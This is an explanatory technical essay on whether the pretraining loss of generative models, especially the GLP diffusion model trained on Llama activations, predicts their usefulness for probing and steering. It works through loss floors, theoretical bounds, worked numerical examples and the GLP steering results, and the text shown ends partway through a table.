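# Whether the pretraining loss of a generative model predicts its usefulness for interpretability and steering

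## What do "pretraining loss" and "downstream utility" mean, and what would it take for one to predict the other?

A generative model is a statistical model of a dataset that can produce new samples resembling the data. Large language models assign probabilities to the next piece of text and sample from them repeatedly to produce an essay or a program. Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it step by step. They are best known for generating images, but researchers have recently applied them to other data, including the internal states of other neural networks. Training either kind of model means adjusting its parameters to lower a single number, the pretraining loss, which is the model's average error on the data.

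Downstream utility is how well a trained model serves a task people want it for, measured by the task's own score. A company may want a language model that answers questions correctly, while a researcher in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, may want a tool that finds concepts in a network or changes its behaviour. Testing a model on every possible task is laborious, but training already produces a loss, which makes the loss a convenient substitute. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) describes this substitution as common practice in language modelling and disputes it. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trains a diffusion model called GLP on the internal states of a language model and concludes that GLP's loss is "a reliable predictor of downstream utility". The strength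 of that conclusion depends on what "predictor" means.

### The two losses

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss on one token is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed: about 0.69 if that probability was one half, about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The average over a body of text is the next-token cross-entropy:

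L = −E[ log p(next token | tokens so far) ]

The average loss cannot reach zero on real text, because text is partly unpredictable. After "she ordered a cup of", both "tea" and "coffee" are reasonable. Similarly, a model of fair coin tosses can do no better than give each side a probability of one half, so its average loss cannot fall below 0.69. The minimum depends only on the data. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) note in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* that for text it is the conditional entropy, meaning the uncertainty that remains about the next token once the preceding ones are known.

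The part of the loss above this minimum is the excess loss. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, call it the reducible loss and write the whole as

L = S(True) + D(True ‖ Model)

where S is the entropy of the data and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities lie from the true ones, which is zero only when the two agree exactly. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) defines reducible error in the same way and expects it to have two parts, one due to limited data and one due to limited model size. The distinction matters for reading results. A fall from 2.00 to 1.95 looks trivial, but if the floor is at 1.90 the model has halved its excess loss.

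Liu and colleagues generated artificial text from known sources, such as a random grammar, so they could calculate the loss floor exactly (3.196 for the grammar). For natural data, the floor has to be estimated. Henighan and colleagues trained models of many sizes and fitted the curve L(x) = L∞ + (x₀/x)^α, where x is the model's size or the computation used to train it and L∞ is the floor. This worked well for images, but for natural language they could not get a meaningful estimate even from the largest models then available. A figure for excess loss on real data therefore usually depends on a fitted curve, and any error in the fit makes the figure wrong too.

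Activations and pixels are continuous numbers, and diffusion models for such data need a different loss. The one that matters most here is the flow-matching loss. A training step, as Luo and colleagues set it out in pseudocode, goes like this. Take a data vector z₀, rescaled so that each coordinate has mean zero and variance one across the dataset. Draw a vector e of random Gaussian noise of the same length and a random number t between 0 and 1. Mix the two:

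zₜ = (1 − t)z₀ + te

The network receives zₜ and t and predicts e − z₀, the direction from the data to the noise. The loss is the mean squared difference between its prediction and the true e − z₀. To generate a sample, one starts from pure noise at t = 1 and takes small steps opposite to the predicted direction until t = 0.

If the vectors have only one entry, and z₀ = 2, e = −1 and t = 0.25, the mixture is 1.25 and the target is −3, so a network that outputs −2.5 has a squared error of 0.25. But z₀ = 1 and e = 2 also give a mixture of 1.25, with a target of +1, and no network can output both targets for the same input. *Improved Mean Flows* (2025) points out that many pairs of data and noise lead to the same mixture, so the real target is the average of their targets, which it calls the marginal velocity. *Improved Distributional Diffusion Models* (2026) likewise gives this conditional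 mean as the output that minimises the loss. If the two pairs above were the only candidates and equally likely, the best output would be −1, with an unavoidable squared error of 4. The flow-matching loss therefore has a floor too, equal to the variance of the targets around their mean, and the loss above that floor is the average squared distance between the network's output and that mean.

The loss floor differs between datasets and between encodings of the same dataset. For one set of web images, Henighan and colleagues estimated a floor of 2.20 per token when the images were encoded as 32×32 pixels and 3.99 when they were encoded as a 16×16 grid of learned codes. A lower loss on one encoding than on another therefore isn't evidence of a better model.

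Researchers can measure loss on the training data or on held-out data, which the model did not train on. Held-out loss is the safer measure, because a model can lower its training loss by memorising examples. In language modelling the gap between the two is typically small because the training corpus is so large, as Liu and colleagues point out. When training makes only a single pass over the data, as it did for GLP, every batch is new to the model when its loss is measured, so the training loss is nearly as good a measure as the held-out loss.

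### Activations, and what people do with them

A neural network computes in layers. The activation at one layer for one token is a vector of numbers, 2,048 of them in the smaller of the two Llama language models that Luo and colleagues studied. Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to a running total, usually called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the residual stream as a shared communication channel. The host model is the network whose activations are being studied.

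A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from these activations. For example, one might run a thousand film reviews through a host model, record the activation at the last token of each, and fit a logistic regression to separate favourable reviews from hostile ones. A 1-D probe uses only one number from the activation vector, so it tests whether a single unit of the network corresponds to one concept.

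The usual score for a probe is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is random guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation. Suppose two favourable reviews score 0.9 and 0.4, and two hostile ones score 0.5 and 0.1. The favourable review scores higher in three of the four possible favourable-hostile pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

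A good probe score is weaker evidence about the model being probed than it may seem. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that researchers often take such a score as a sign that the information is present and easy to extract. Barez and colleagues stress that a network may carry information that its later layers never use, and that a flexible enough probe can score well by exploiting noise. One check is to train the same probe on random labels and see how well it still scores.

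Steering tests something closer to use, since it changes the activations while the model runs. The simplest method subtracts the average activation on gloomy text from the average on cheerful text, then adds a multiple of the difference at some layer while the model writes. If this works, the continuation is more cheerful. The multiple sets the strength of the steering. A small multiple may have no visible effect, but a large one can push the activation off-manifold, into a region that ordinary input never produces, and the text degenerates into repetition or nonsense. Luo and colleagues treat this as a trade-off between concept strength and fluency, and in part of their work another language model grades each from 0 to 2. Any single "steering score" therefore depends on how concept strength is weighted against fluency.

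Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the main existing tool for finding concepts without labels. An SAE rebuilds an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. For the word "Paris" it might use a few dozen features out of tens of thousands, including one that is active on capital cities and another on France. In the standard form given by Barez and colleagues, the loss is the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the total strength of the active features. Even this loss seems to have a floor above zero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that curves fitted to SAE losses were substantially worse without a floor. This was surprising, because an autoencoder of unlimited size could copy its input perfectly. The paper tentatively suggests that some of what activations contain has little or no structure.

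Probe AUC, concept strength, fluency and a language model's exam accuracy all measure utility, but they don't necessarily improve together. A loss might therefore predict one but not another.

### Four things that "loss predicts utility" can mean

Papers that report a link between loss and usefulness do not always separate the following claims, which need different evidence.

1. Along one training recipe, loss and usefulness improve together (the trend claim).
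2. Models with equal loss are equally useful, whatever their size and however much data they trained on (the equal-loss claim).
3. A curve fitted on small models forecasts how useful larger ones will be (the forecasting claim).
4. Of two different designs, the one with the lower loss is the more useful (the selection claim).

The trend claim is the easiest to support. To test it, researchers save copies of the model during training (checkpoints), measure loss and utility on each, and compute the correlation. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng et al., 2024) uses both the Pearson coefficient, which measures how closely the points fit a straight line, and the Spearman coefficient, which measures how consistently one quantity rises or falls with the other. Lower loss is better, so a coefficient near −1 supports the claim. This test is easy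 to pass, though, because many properties of a network drift in one direction as it trains or grows, and any two of them will correlate even if they have little to do with each other.

A correlation between loss and downstream scores is not enough to show that models with equal loss score the same. That requires comparing models that reached the same loss by different routes. If their scores match, size and training data add nothing to the prediction once the loss is known. Du and colleagues claim this for language models, provided that the corpus, tokenization and architecture stay fixed. Liu and colleagues found the opposite on simplified text, where larger models did better than smaller ones at almost the same loss, most clearly when the loss was close to its minimum.

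The equal-loss claim can be true even when the forecasting claim is false, as the results of Du and colleagues show. On MMLU, an exam with four options per question, their models scored about 25%, the level of chance, until the loss fell to roughly 2.2, and only then began to improve. Models of different sizes lay on the same curve, so equal loss did go with equal scores. But someone who had only seen models with losses above 2.2 would have had no reason to forecast scores above chance. Forecasts can also succeed when the equal-loss claim is false. If developers always enlarge model and dataset by the same rule, a fitted curve can include the effect of size and forecast the next model's score correctly, even though two models of different sizes at the same loss would score differently.

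The selection claim perhaps matters most in practice, because people use the loss to choose between designs. Liu and colleagues mention work on more efficient transformers that compares variants by the pretraining loss they reach with the same computation. They also cite a finding by Tay and colleagues that a narrow, deep transformer outperformed a wide, shallow one with the same loss. When designs differ in this way, the one with slightly lower loss can be the worse choice. More basically, the two losses must be on the same scale. An SAE's loss includes a penalty that a diffusion model's loss does not, and the two networks predict different things, so comparing their losses cannot show which is the better tool.

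### An invented example

The made-up numbers below are for three checkpoints each of a small and a large diffusion model, both trained on the same activations. The score is the AUC of a 1-D probe on the model's hidden units.

| Model | Loss | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Small, early | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Small, middle | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Small, late | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Large, early | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Large, middle | 0.70 | 0.84 |
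| Large, late | 0.60 | 0.88 |

The Pearson correlation between loss and AUC is −0.90 across all six checkpoints and exactly −1 within each model. The trend claim holds, since training either model for longer lowers its loss and raises its AUC.

The equal-loss claim fails. At a loss of 0.80, the small model scores 0.74 and the large one 0.80. At a loss of 0.70, they score 0.78 and 0.84. The large model leads by 0.06 in both cases, so something about size helps the probe in a way the loss doesn't reflect. The pooled correlation hides this because the large model also tends to have the lower loss. Pooling also overstates the benefit of training. A straight line fitted to all six points gives an AUC gain of about 0.056 for each 0.10 drop in loss, but the gain within either model is only 0.04.

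A line through the three small checkpoints predicts an AUC of 0.82 at a loss of 0.60, but the large model reaches 0.88 at that loss. Someone choosing between the late small checkpoint and the early large one by loss would pick the small one, which has the lower loss (0.70), and get a probe with an AUC of 0.78 instead of 0.80.

With real models, the gap would also have to be distinguishable from noise. Luo and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals of about ±0.03 for AUCs averaged over 113 probing tasks, so an advantage half the size of the one in the invented example could be hard to establish from the averages alone. Comparing the two models task by task would be a more sensitive test, since some tasks are hard for both.

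## Why should a lower loss make a model more useful, and where does the argument fail?

Training lowers the loss by moving a model's predictions closer to the best possible ones, which should help with any task that relies on those predictions. This is the whole argument for using loss to predict usefulness, and it is a good one for some uses. It is weaker when errors on the task's inputs contribute little to the average loss, and weaker still when people use something other than the model's predictions.

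### What a fall in the loss measures

Write u for the flow-matching target e − z₀, v for the network's output, and m for the best possible output, which is the average of u over all the pairs of data and noise that give the same noisy vector zₜ at noise level t. *Better Source, Better Flow* (2026) splits the squared error by adding and subtracting m:

‖v − u‖² = ‖v − m‖² + ‖m − u‖² + 2⟨v − m, m − u⟩

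Now average over all the pairs that give one particular zₜ at one particular t. The network's input is the same each time, so v − m stays fixed, while m − u averages to zero because m is the mean of u. The last term vanishes. Averaging over all inputs then gives

loss = E‖v − m‖² + E‖m − u‖²

*A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (2026) derives the same result from a standard identity about projections. The loss floor, E‖m − u‖², doesn't contain the network's output v, so changing the network can't affect it. Only the excess loss, E‖v − m‖², measures how good the network is.

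In the earlier one-number example, with targets of −3 and +1, a network that outputs −2.5 has squared errors of 0.25 and 12.25, which average 6.25. The floor accounts for 4 of this, and the other 2.25 is the squared distance from −2.5 to the best output, −1. The output is close to the target in one pair, but it is still a poor output for that input.

Two models trained on the same activations with the same noise settings have the same floor, so the difference between their losses equals the difference between their excess losses. This doesn't hold across layers or host models, where the floors differ. Luo and colleagues fitted a floor of 0.52 for GLP on the middle layer of the smaller Llama. By that fit, lowering the loss from 0.60 to 0.56 halves the excess loss, which they estimate takes 60 times as much computation.

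In *Diagnosing and Improving Diffusion Models by Estimating the Optimal Loss Value*, Xu, Luo and colleagues (2025) estimate the floor from the training data, without fitting a curve. For each noisy example, they average the clean examples, weighting each by how likely it was to have produced the noisy one. This average is the best possible denoised output, and its remaining error gives the floor. They caution that a model that reached this floor might have overfitted, since the estimate treats a finite training set as the whole distribution. The estimate still seems useful as a yardstick, because subtracting it made the loss of image models with 120 million to 1.5 billion parameters follow a power law in computation more closely.

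### A guarantee for text classification

*A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020) turns the intuition into a theorem about language models. It first recasts classification as sentence completion. For example, a model can classify a film review if we add the words "This movie is" and compare the probabilities that the next word is "good" or "boring". More generally, a classifier can give every word in the vocabulary a weight, multiply each weight by that word's probability of coming next, and add up the results. The sign of the total determines the class.

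They assume that this procedure works with the true probabilities. They call a task (τ, B)-natural if some set of weights, none larger than B in absolute value, achieves an average classification loss of at most τ. This loss can be, for example, the hinge loss, which is zero for a correct answer with enough margin and 1 for a classifier that always outputs zero. Sentiment and topic plausibly meet the assumption because they affect which words come next, but whether a review has an even number of words probably doesn't.

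The theorem also needs a measure of how well the training text covers the task's text. This is γ, which equals 1 if the two have the same distribution and 0.001 if the task's text makes up a thousandth of the training text. For a language model with excess loss ε, the guarantee is

task loss ≤ τ + √(2B²ε/γ)

The proof keeps the weights that work on the true probabilities and applies them to the model's probabilities instead.

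1. The extra classification loss cannot exceed the root-mean-square change in the classifier's score.
2. The average squared change over the task's text is at most 1/γ times the average over the training text.
3. On any given text, the squared change in the score is at most 2B² times the excess loss there. This follows from Pinsker's inequality, which limits how far apart two probability distributions can be when the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is small.

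With the invented values B = 2, ε = 0.02 and γ = 1, the square-root term in the bound is 0.4. Halving the term to 0.2 requires cutting the excess loss ε by a factor of four, to 0.005. If γ is 0.001 and ε is still 0.02, the term is about 12.6. The bound is then uninformative, because a classifier that ignores the text has a hinge loss of only 1.

The bound is weak for small γ because it allows for the worst case. Saunshi and colleagues note that a model could have an error of 1,000ε on the thousandth of the text that matters for the task and no error anywhere else. They expect real errors to be more even, and they prove a tighter version that replaces γ with a measure of how the model's actual errors carry over to the task. That measure is close to 1 when the model's errors on the task's text resemble its errors elsewhere.

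Their experiments with a small GPT-2 model support the assumption about tasks. A linear classifier using the model's next-word probabilities for at most 30 relevant words correctly classified 82.6% of sentences in a standard sentiment dataset and 83.8% of articles in a news dataset with four categories.

However, the theorem gives only an upper bound on error, so it can't rank two models, which is what people usually want a loss to do. With τ = 0.1 and the numbers above, it guarantees a task loss of at most 0.5 for the model with ε = 0.02 and at most 0.3 for the model with ε = 0.005. Their actual task losses could still be 0.15 and 0.25, in which case the model with the higher ε would do better on the task.

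The theorem also concerns the model's output probabilities, whereas most people who build classifiers on a language model use its hidden features. On the same two datasets, GPT-2's 768 hidden features gave accuracies of 87.5% and 90.7%, well above what the word probabilities achieved. Saunshi and colleagues extend the guarantee to hidden features by assuming that these features are linearly related to the average word embedding, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities. The relation held only loosely in GPT-2, where the best linear fit left 18% to 39% of the squared size of those averages unexplained, depending on the dataset. They acknowledge that their analysis doesn't fully explain why the hidden features do better.

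Liu and colleagues point out that theories of this kind generally treat the model as a black box, regardless of how it represents the probabilities. A look-up table of correct probabilities would satisfy the theorem as well as a trained network would.

### A small cost in likelihood for almost useless samples

Even when people do use a model's output, a good score can coexist with terrible results. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, describe a simple case. Take a good image model p and a bad one q that produces white noise. Build a mixture that draws from p 1% of the time and from q 99% of the time. Since q's contribution to the probability of an image can't be negative,

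log(0.01p + 0.99q) ≥ log(0.01p) = log p − log 100

The mixture's log-likelihood is therefore at most log 100, or about 4.61 nats, below that of p. (A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms.) A colour image of 32×32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, so the drop is at most about 0.0015 nats per number. Theis and colleagues note that the log-likelihoods of real models on such images can differ by thousands of nats. Someone comparing models by likelihood would barely notice the difference between p and the mixture, even though 99 of every 100 samples from the mixture would be noise.

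A mixture that uses stored training images instead of white noise also produces convincing pictures 99% of the time, and its log-likelihood is again at most 4.61 nats below the original model's. In high dimensions, then, sample quality and likelihood are nearly independent.

But the mixture that generates mostly noise is still a good denoiser and classifier. Given an image x, the weight it places on the good model's answer is

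α = σ(ln p(x) − ln q(x) − ln 99)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If x is only 10 nats more likely under p than under q, α is already about 0.996, and for a real image the difference will usually be far larger. The input itself reveals which component applies. Theis and colleagues conclude that researchers should evaluate a generative model directly on the application they intend it for.

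This matters for steering because cleaning up a steered activation starts from an actual activation with noise added, not from pure noise. The task is closer to denoising an image than to generating one from scratch, so a model that generates poor samples may still do it well. The specific limit of 4.61 nats does not apply to GLP, because GLP's loss is a squared error rather than a log-likelihood.

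### The same loss with a full code or an empty one

Hidden representations raise a different problem, which is easiest to see in a variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE has an encoder that turns each image into a random code and a decoder that assigns probabilities to images given the code. *Fixing a Broken ELBO* (Alemi, Poole and colleagues, 2017) writes the usual VAE loss as D + R. The distortion D is the reconstruction error in nats, and the rate R is an upper bound on the information the code carries about the image. The negative of this loss is the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which is a lower bound on the log-likelihood.

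The loss is the sum of the distortion D and the rate R, so moving one nat from D to R leaves it unchanged. If the decoder is powerful enough to model images on its own, the loss can be very low even when the code contains no information about the image.

Alemi and colleagues first demonstrated this on artificial data. A hidden binary variable took one of its values 70% of the time, and they added noise so that each observation carried 0.5 nats of information about it. A VAE trained on the usual loss reproduced the distribution of the observations but had a rate of only 0.0002 nats. They then trained the same model to minimise distortion at a target rate of 0.5 nats. It reproduced this distribution equally well, with a rate of 0.4999 nats, and its codes formed two clusters matching the two hidden values. Dozens of random initialisations gave nearly the same results. They chose the target rate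 using their knowledge of how the data were generated, which the usual loss does not provide.

They found the same pattern on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The table shows four training runs of one architecture. The factor β multiplies R during training, and β = 1 gives the usual loss.

| β | Rate R | Distortion D | D + R | What survives reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 0.0004 | 80.6 | 80.6 | Nothing about the input (an 8 came back as a 3) |
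| 1.0 | 6.2 | 74.1 | 80.3 | The digit and the width of its strokes |
| 0.15 | 120.3 | 8.1 | 128 | The digit and its style |
| 0.1 | 156 | 4.8 | 161 | Nearly every pixel |

Identifying one of ten equally common digits takes log 10, or about 2.3 nats, so a code with at most 0.0004 nats can't do it. Yet that model's loss is only 0.3 nats higher than the loss of the model whose code preserved the digit. Across 209 runs of 12 architectures, the lowest loss was 80.2, at a rate of zero. On Omniglot, a dataset of handwritten characters, Alemi and colleagues found 14 models with losses between 90.37 and 91.2 and rates from 0.0074 to 10.92 nats. You could learn almost nothing from these models' losses about which had a usable code.

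An activation diffusion model can't fail in quite this way. A VAE's decoder can ignore the code, but a denoising network has to compute its output from its hidden units, so those units must carry information about the input for its predictions to be good. The network can still arrange that information in different ways.

### Using the predictions or the hidden units

GLP has two uses that differ in this respect. To correct a steered activation, Luo and colleagues mix it with noise at t = 0.5 and follow GLP's predictions back to t = 0 over 20 noise levels. Here GLP serves as a prior, a model of what activations normally look like. The calculation uses only GLP's predictions, so two networks with identical predictions would return the same result from the same noisy activation, even if their internals differed.

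Luo and colleagues find concepts by passing a noised activation through GLP once and recording the hidden units (the meta-neurons). They ignore the prediction, so GLP serves as an encoder here. *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models* (Hinjos and Urcelay, 2026) similarly separates two uses of GLP, as a "prior" for editing and as a "lens" on protein representations.

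The loss constrains a model's hidden units only through the predictions they produce. Suppose a network has two hidden units, a and b, each of which is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a is +1 exactly when the text is about baseball. A 1-D probe on a has an AUC of 1. If we replace the two units with a + b and a − b, and change the next layer so that it recovers the original values, the predictions and the loss stay the same. But each new unit is 2 or 0 for baseball and 0 or −2 for everything else, so a 1-D probe on either one has an AUC of only 0.875, counting ties as half. A probe can still separate the texts perfectly, but only by reading both units.

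Real networks have less freedom than this. They apply nonlinear functions to individual units, so mixing two units will usually change the output in a way the next layer can't simply undo. Training may also tend to put concepts into separate units as the predictions improve, since identifying the concepts an activation represents should help in removing noise from it. In that case a lower loss would be a sign of better 1-D probes, but it wouldn't measure how good they are.

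This suggests that the loss should predict GLP's usefulness as a prior more reliably than its usefulness as an encoder. This is an inference rather than a finding, and there are two reasons to doubt that the loss reliably predicts usefulness even for the prior.

One weakness in the argument is that GLP's loss is averaged over ordinary activations, while strong steering pushes activations off-manifold. In the terms of Saunshi and colleagues, γ could be close to zero. Adding noise should help by making steered activations harder to distinguish from ordinary ones, but it presumably helps less as the steering gets stronger.

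The argument may also fail because even a perfect prior might correct too much. Its predictions pull activations back towards typical ones, which may also remove the concept the user added. Luo and colleagues describe the starting noise level as a compromise, since more noise allows more correction but preserves less of the original signal. This compromise would remain even if the excess loss were zero.

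### Averaging over noise levels

GLP's training draws t uniformly between 0 and 1, so its loss gives every noise level equal weight, but steering and probing use only some of these levels. Steering starts at t = 0.5 and uses no higher level. For probing, Luo and colleagues read the meta-neurons at a single level, t = 0.1 when comparing GLP with other methods and t = 0.5 when studying the effect of scale.

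A model can therefore have a lower average loss but a higher loss over the range of t that steering uses. For example, model A might have an excess loss of 0.02 for t below 0.5 and 0.10 above it, while model B has 0.06 below and 0.04 above. B has the lower average, 0.05 against 0.06 for A. But steering uses the range below 0.5, where B's excess loss is three times A's.

The same excess loss also produces a smaller error in the estimated clean activation at lower noise levels. Since zₜ = z₀ + t(e − z₀), the network's estimate of the clean activation is zₜ − tv, and its squared error is t² times the squared error in v. An excess loss of 0.04 therefore adds 0.01 to the squared error in the clean activation at t = 0.5, but only 0.0004 at t = 0.1.

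The raw loss at each level t doesn't by itself show where a model fits badly, because the floor also changes with t. If the data were standard Gaussian noise, the floor per coordinate would be 1/((1 − t)² + t²), which is 1 at t = 0 and t = 1 and rises to 2 at t = 0.5. Even a perfect model would then have its highest loss at t = 0.5.

The loss also averages over coordinates. The smaller Llama has 2,048 of them, so an extra squared error of 1 in one coordinate, equal to its entire variance after rescaling, would raise the loss by about 0.0005. If a concept depended on that coordinate alone, the generative model could fail to capture it with almost no effect on the loss.

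Xu and colleagues found evidence that the distribution of errors over noise levels matters in practice. They compared several standard diffusion models on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images, after converting all their losses to the same scale and subtracting the floor to get the excess loss. They measured sample quality by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares generated images with real ones and is lower for better samples. Among four models that fitted well at high noise, a larger excess loss was associated with better samples around the noise level where the floor begins to rise from zero. A smaller excess loss was associated with better samples only at lower noise levels.

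Four models are too few to establish a correlation, but Xu and colleagues also ran an intervention, retraining with a schedule they designed to put more weight on the lower noise levels. The FID of a flow-matching model fell from 2.24 to 2.03 on CIFAR-10 without class labels, and from 3.06 to 2.29 on the larger ImageNet-64 dataset. Different noise levels may matter for activations than for images. For GLP, the excess loss from t = 0 to 0.5 would be more informative about steering, and the excess loss at the single noise level where the probe reads the meta-neurons would be more informative about probing.

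## Does a lower diffusion loss make a better tool for steering language models?

In the one experiment that tests this directly, GLPs with a lower loss improved steering more. But the experiment covers only strong steering of one concept on one host model. The two curves that Luo and colleagues fitted to its results also give different estimates of how much lowering the loss further would help.

### GLP's construction and training

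Luo and colleagues trained GLP on one billion activations from the residual stream of a Llama model. They ran the Llama model on FineWeb, a large corpus of web text, and recorded each token's activation at a single layer. Their scaling experiments use the middle layer of Llama1B. They also trained a GLP for the larger Llama8B.

Each activation is a separate data point. GLP receives no information about neighbouring tokens, so it can model which activations are typical in general but not which are typical at a given point in a sentence. It therefore has no use for attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens in a transformer. Instead it is a stack of multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks modelled on the ones in Llama. Each hidden unit in a block computes

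SiLU(w₁ · z) × (w₂ · z)

where z is the block's input, w₁ and w₂ are learned weights, and SiLU is a smooth function that is close to zero for large negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones. These hidden units are the meta-neurons.

For Llama1B, Luo and colleagues trained GLPs of several sizes, from 0.5 to 3.3 billion parameters, so the largest is about three times the size of its host. Each made one pass over the data. By the usual estimate of six arithmetic operations per parameter per training example, a full run takes about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations (FLOPs) for the smallest model and 2 × 10¹⁹ for the largest. The loss fell smoothly with the computation C, close to the curve

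L(C) = 0.52 + 435.1 C^(−0.169)

These are training losses with no held-out measurement, which matters little because the model made only one pass through the data. But the curve covers only unsteered activations.

Luo and colleagues also tested whether GLP could generate realistic activations from pure noise. They used the Fréchet distance, the calculation behind FID, which compares the means and covariances of two sets of vectors. The final single-layer GLP for Llama1B had a distance of 0.55 from real activations. A second version, trained on all 16 layers of Llama1B and given each activation's layer as an input, had a distance of 0.66 on the same middle layer. A low distance is evidence that the generated activations are realistic, but two sets can have the same means and covariances and still differ in other ways.

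They also plotted real and generated activations along the two directions in which real activations vary most. The two sets were hard to tell apart, but so were real activations and a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions of them. Reconstruction is an easier task than generation because it starts from real activations.

### How the correction works

The user chooses what to steer towards by supplying a steering vector from some other method. GLP adjusts the activation after the vector has changed it. The procedure has five steps for each token.

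1. Run the host model up to the chosen layer and take the activation there.
2. Add the steering vector. In the sentiment test its strength, r, is its length divided by the average length of an activation, so at r = 1 the added vector is as long as a typical activation.
3. Rescale the result as in GLP's training and mix it in equal parts with Gaussian noise, which corresponds to t = 0.5.
4. Remove the noise with GLP in 20 steps, from t = 0.5 to t = 0.
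5. Undo the rescaling, put the corrected activation back into the host model and let it continue.

A simplified case shows what this does to the steering vector. Suppose that ordinary activations, measured along one direction, follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and that steering has moved the activation to the value s. Mixing in the noise e gives (s + e)/2. Ordinary activations mixed with noise in the same way have a standard deviation of ½√(σ² + 1). A perfect flow model would rescale the noisy values so that their standard deviation returned to σ, which gives

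corrected value = (s + e) × σ/√(σ² + 1)

On average, the correction keeps 95% of the steered value if σ = 3, 71% if σ = 1, and only 10% if σ = 0.1. It therefore preserves most of the change in directions where ordinary activations vary a lot, and removes most of it in directions where they hardly vary. This is desirable if the concept lies mainly in the high-variance directions and the damage to fluency comes mainly from the low-variance ones. However, real activations aren't Gaussian, and nothing in GLP's training guarantees that the concept and the damage separate this way.

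The corrected value also retains the noise e, which replaces some of the detail in the original activation. Luo and colleagues list this loss of information as a limitation and suggest that a future version could take the clean activation as an additional input.

### The test behind the loss claim

To compare GLPs with different losses, Luo and colleagues steered Llama1B towards positive sentiment. They computed the steering vector as the difference between average activations (DiffMean) on film reviews with sentiment labels. They then had Llama1B continue 100 neutral openings from web text for 20 tokens each, correcting the steered activations with one GLP checkpoint at a time.

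The steering score rose as the GLP's training compute increased and its loss fell. The score is the mean of a language-model judge's 0–2 grades for concept strength and fluency, averaged over steering strengths from r = 1 to r = 2. Both grades improved, so concept strength didn't increase at the expense of fluency.

Luo and colleagues chose strengths of at least 1 because GLP helps most and the checkpoints differ most in that range. This makes the trend easier to see, but the trend may not show how much a user would benefit, since someone steering a model would normally try several strengths and keep the best. Suppose one GLP scores 0.9 at r = 1 and 0.1 at r = 2, and a better-trained one scores 0.9 and 0.5. The average rises from 0.5 to 0.7, but a user who steers at r = 1 gets 0.9 with either GLP.

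Because the score is averaged over fixed steering strengths, GLP could also raise it just by shrinking the steering vector. In the Gaussian case with σ = 1, the correction weakens the steering by 29%. When the steering is too strong to begin with, weakening it should improve fluency whether or not the resulting activation is more realistic. A useful control would be to shrink the vector by the same amount without GLP, then test whether GLP's advantage over this control grows as the loss falls.

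The test also covers only one concept, and its continuations are 20 tokens long. That is enough to detect repetition or nonsense, but not to tell whether the host model stays on topic over several paragraphs or still follows instructions.

### Results from a single GLP

Luo and colleagues ran three more steering tests on Llama8B. Each used a single trained GLP, so the tests show whether the correction helps but not whether a lower loss makes it help more.

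The first was a larger version of the sentiment test, with 1,000 openings. It replaced the language-model judge with a five-point sentiment classifier, and measured fluency by the probability the host model assigned to the text. At a given level of fluency, GLP produced stronger positive and negative sentiment than DiffMean alone. This largely answers the objection about shrinkage, because the comparison doesn't depend on which strength produced each result. If GLP had only shrunk the steering vector, DiffMean at a lower strength would have done equally well.

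Shrinkage may still account for part of the effect at a fixed strength. For positive sentiment, GLP at r = 1.6 gave the same fluency as DiffMean alone at r = 1.2. Luo and colleagues give example continuations at those settings. After the opening "as a young child,", the model wrote "I was a very good student" three times in a row with DiffMean alone, and a sentence about being fascinated by a story with GLP. After an opening about a government announcement, it wrote an endless number without GLP and a plan for a long railway line with it. The railway continuation is clearly more fluent, though not obviously more positive.

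Another test used 500 features from a sparse autoencoder to steer the model, with five instructions for each feature. In some examples, the model expressed the concept but was useless to the person asking. One feature responds to phrases about increases and changes in statistics. When the model was steered with this feature using GLP and asked for things to do on a trip to Okinawa, it produced a series of remarks about temperatures in degrees, which fit the feature but recommended no activities.

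The remaining test used persona vectors, which steer a chatbot towards a character trait. For each of three traits (evil, sycophantic and hallucinating), the host answered 20 questions ten times each. GLP again produced stronger traits at the same fluency. Luo and colleagues had trained this GLP on the base version of Llama8B and applied it to the version trained to follow instructions, so the correction transferred to a closely related host whose activations GLP had not been trained on.

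### Two fits that forecast different things

Luo and colleagues describe the relation between loss and the sentiment score in two ways. In one, the score is a straight line in the loss, f(L) = b + mL. In the other, the score follows a power law in the training computation:

f(C) = 0.63 − 3.92 × 10⁶ C^(−0.420)

Combining this power law with the one for the loss gives a second prediction of the score at each loss. The score would be a linear function of the loss if both power laws had the same exponent, but the exponents are 0.420 for the score and 0.169 for the loss, so the score approaches its limit much faster. Halving the score's distance from 0.63 takes about five times as much computation, while halving the excess loss takes 60 times as much.

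The table gives the values from the two power laws. For comparison, the last column gives the values predicted by a straight line fitted to the first three rows.

| Computation (FLOPs) | Loss | Score from the power law | Score from a straight line in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
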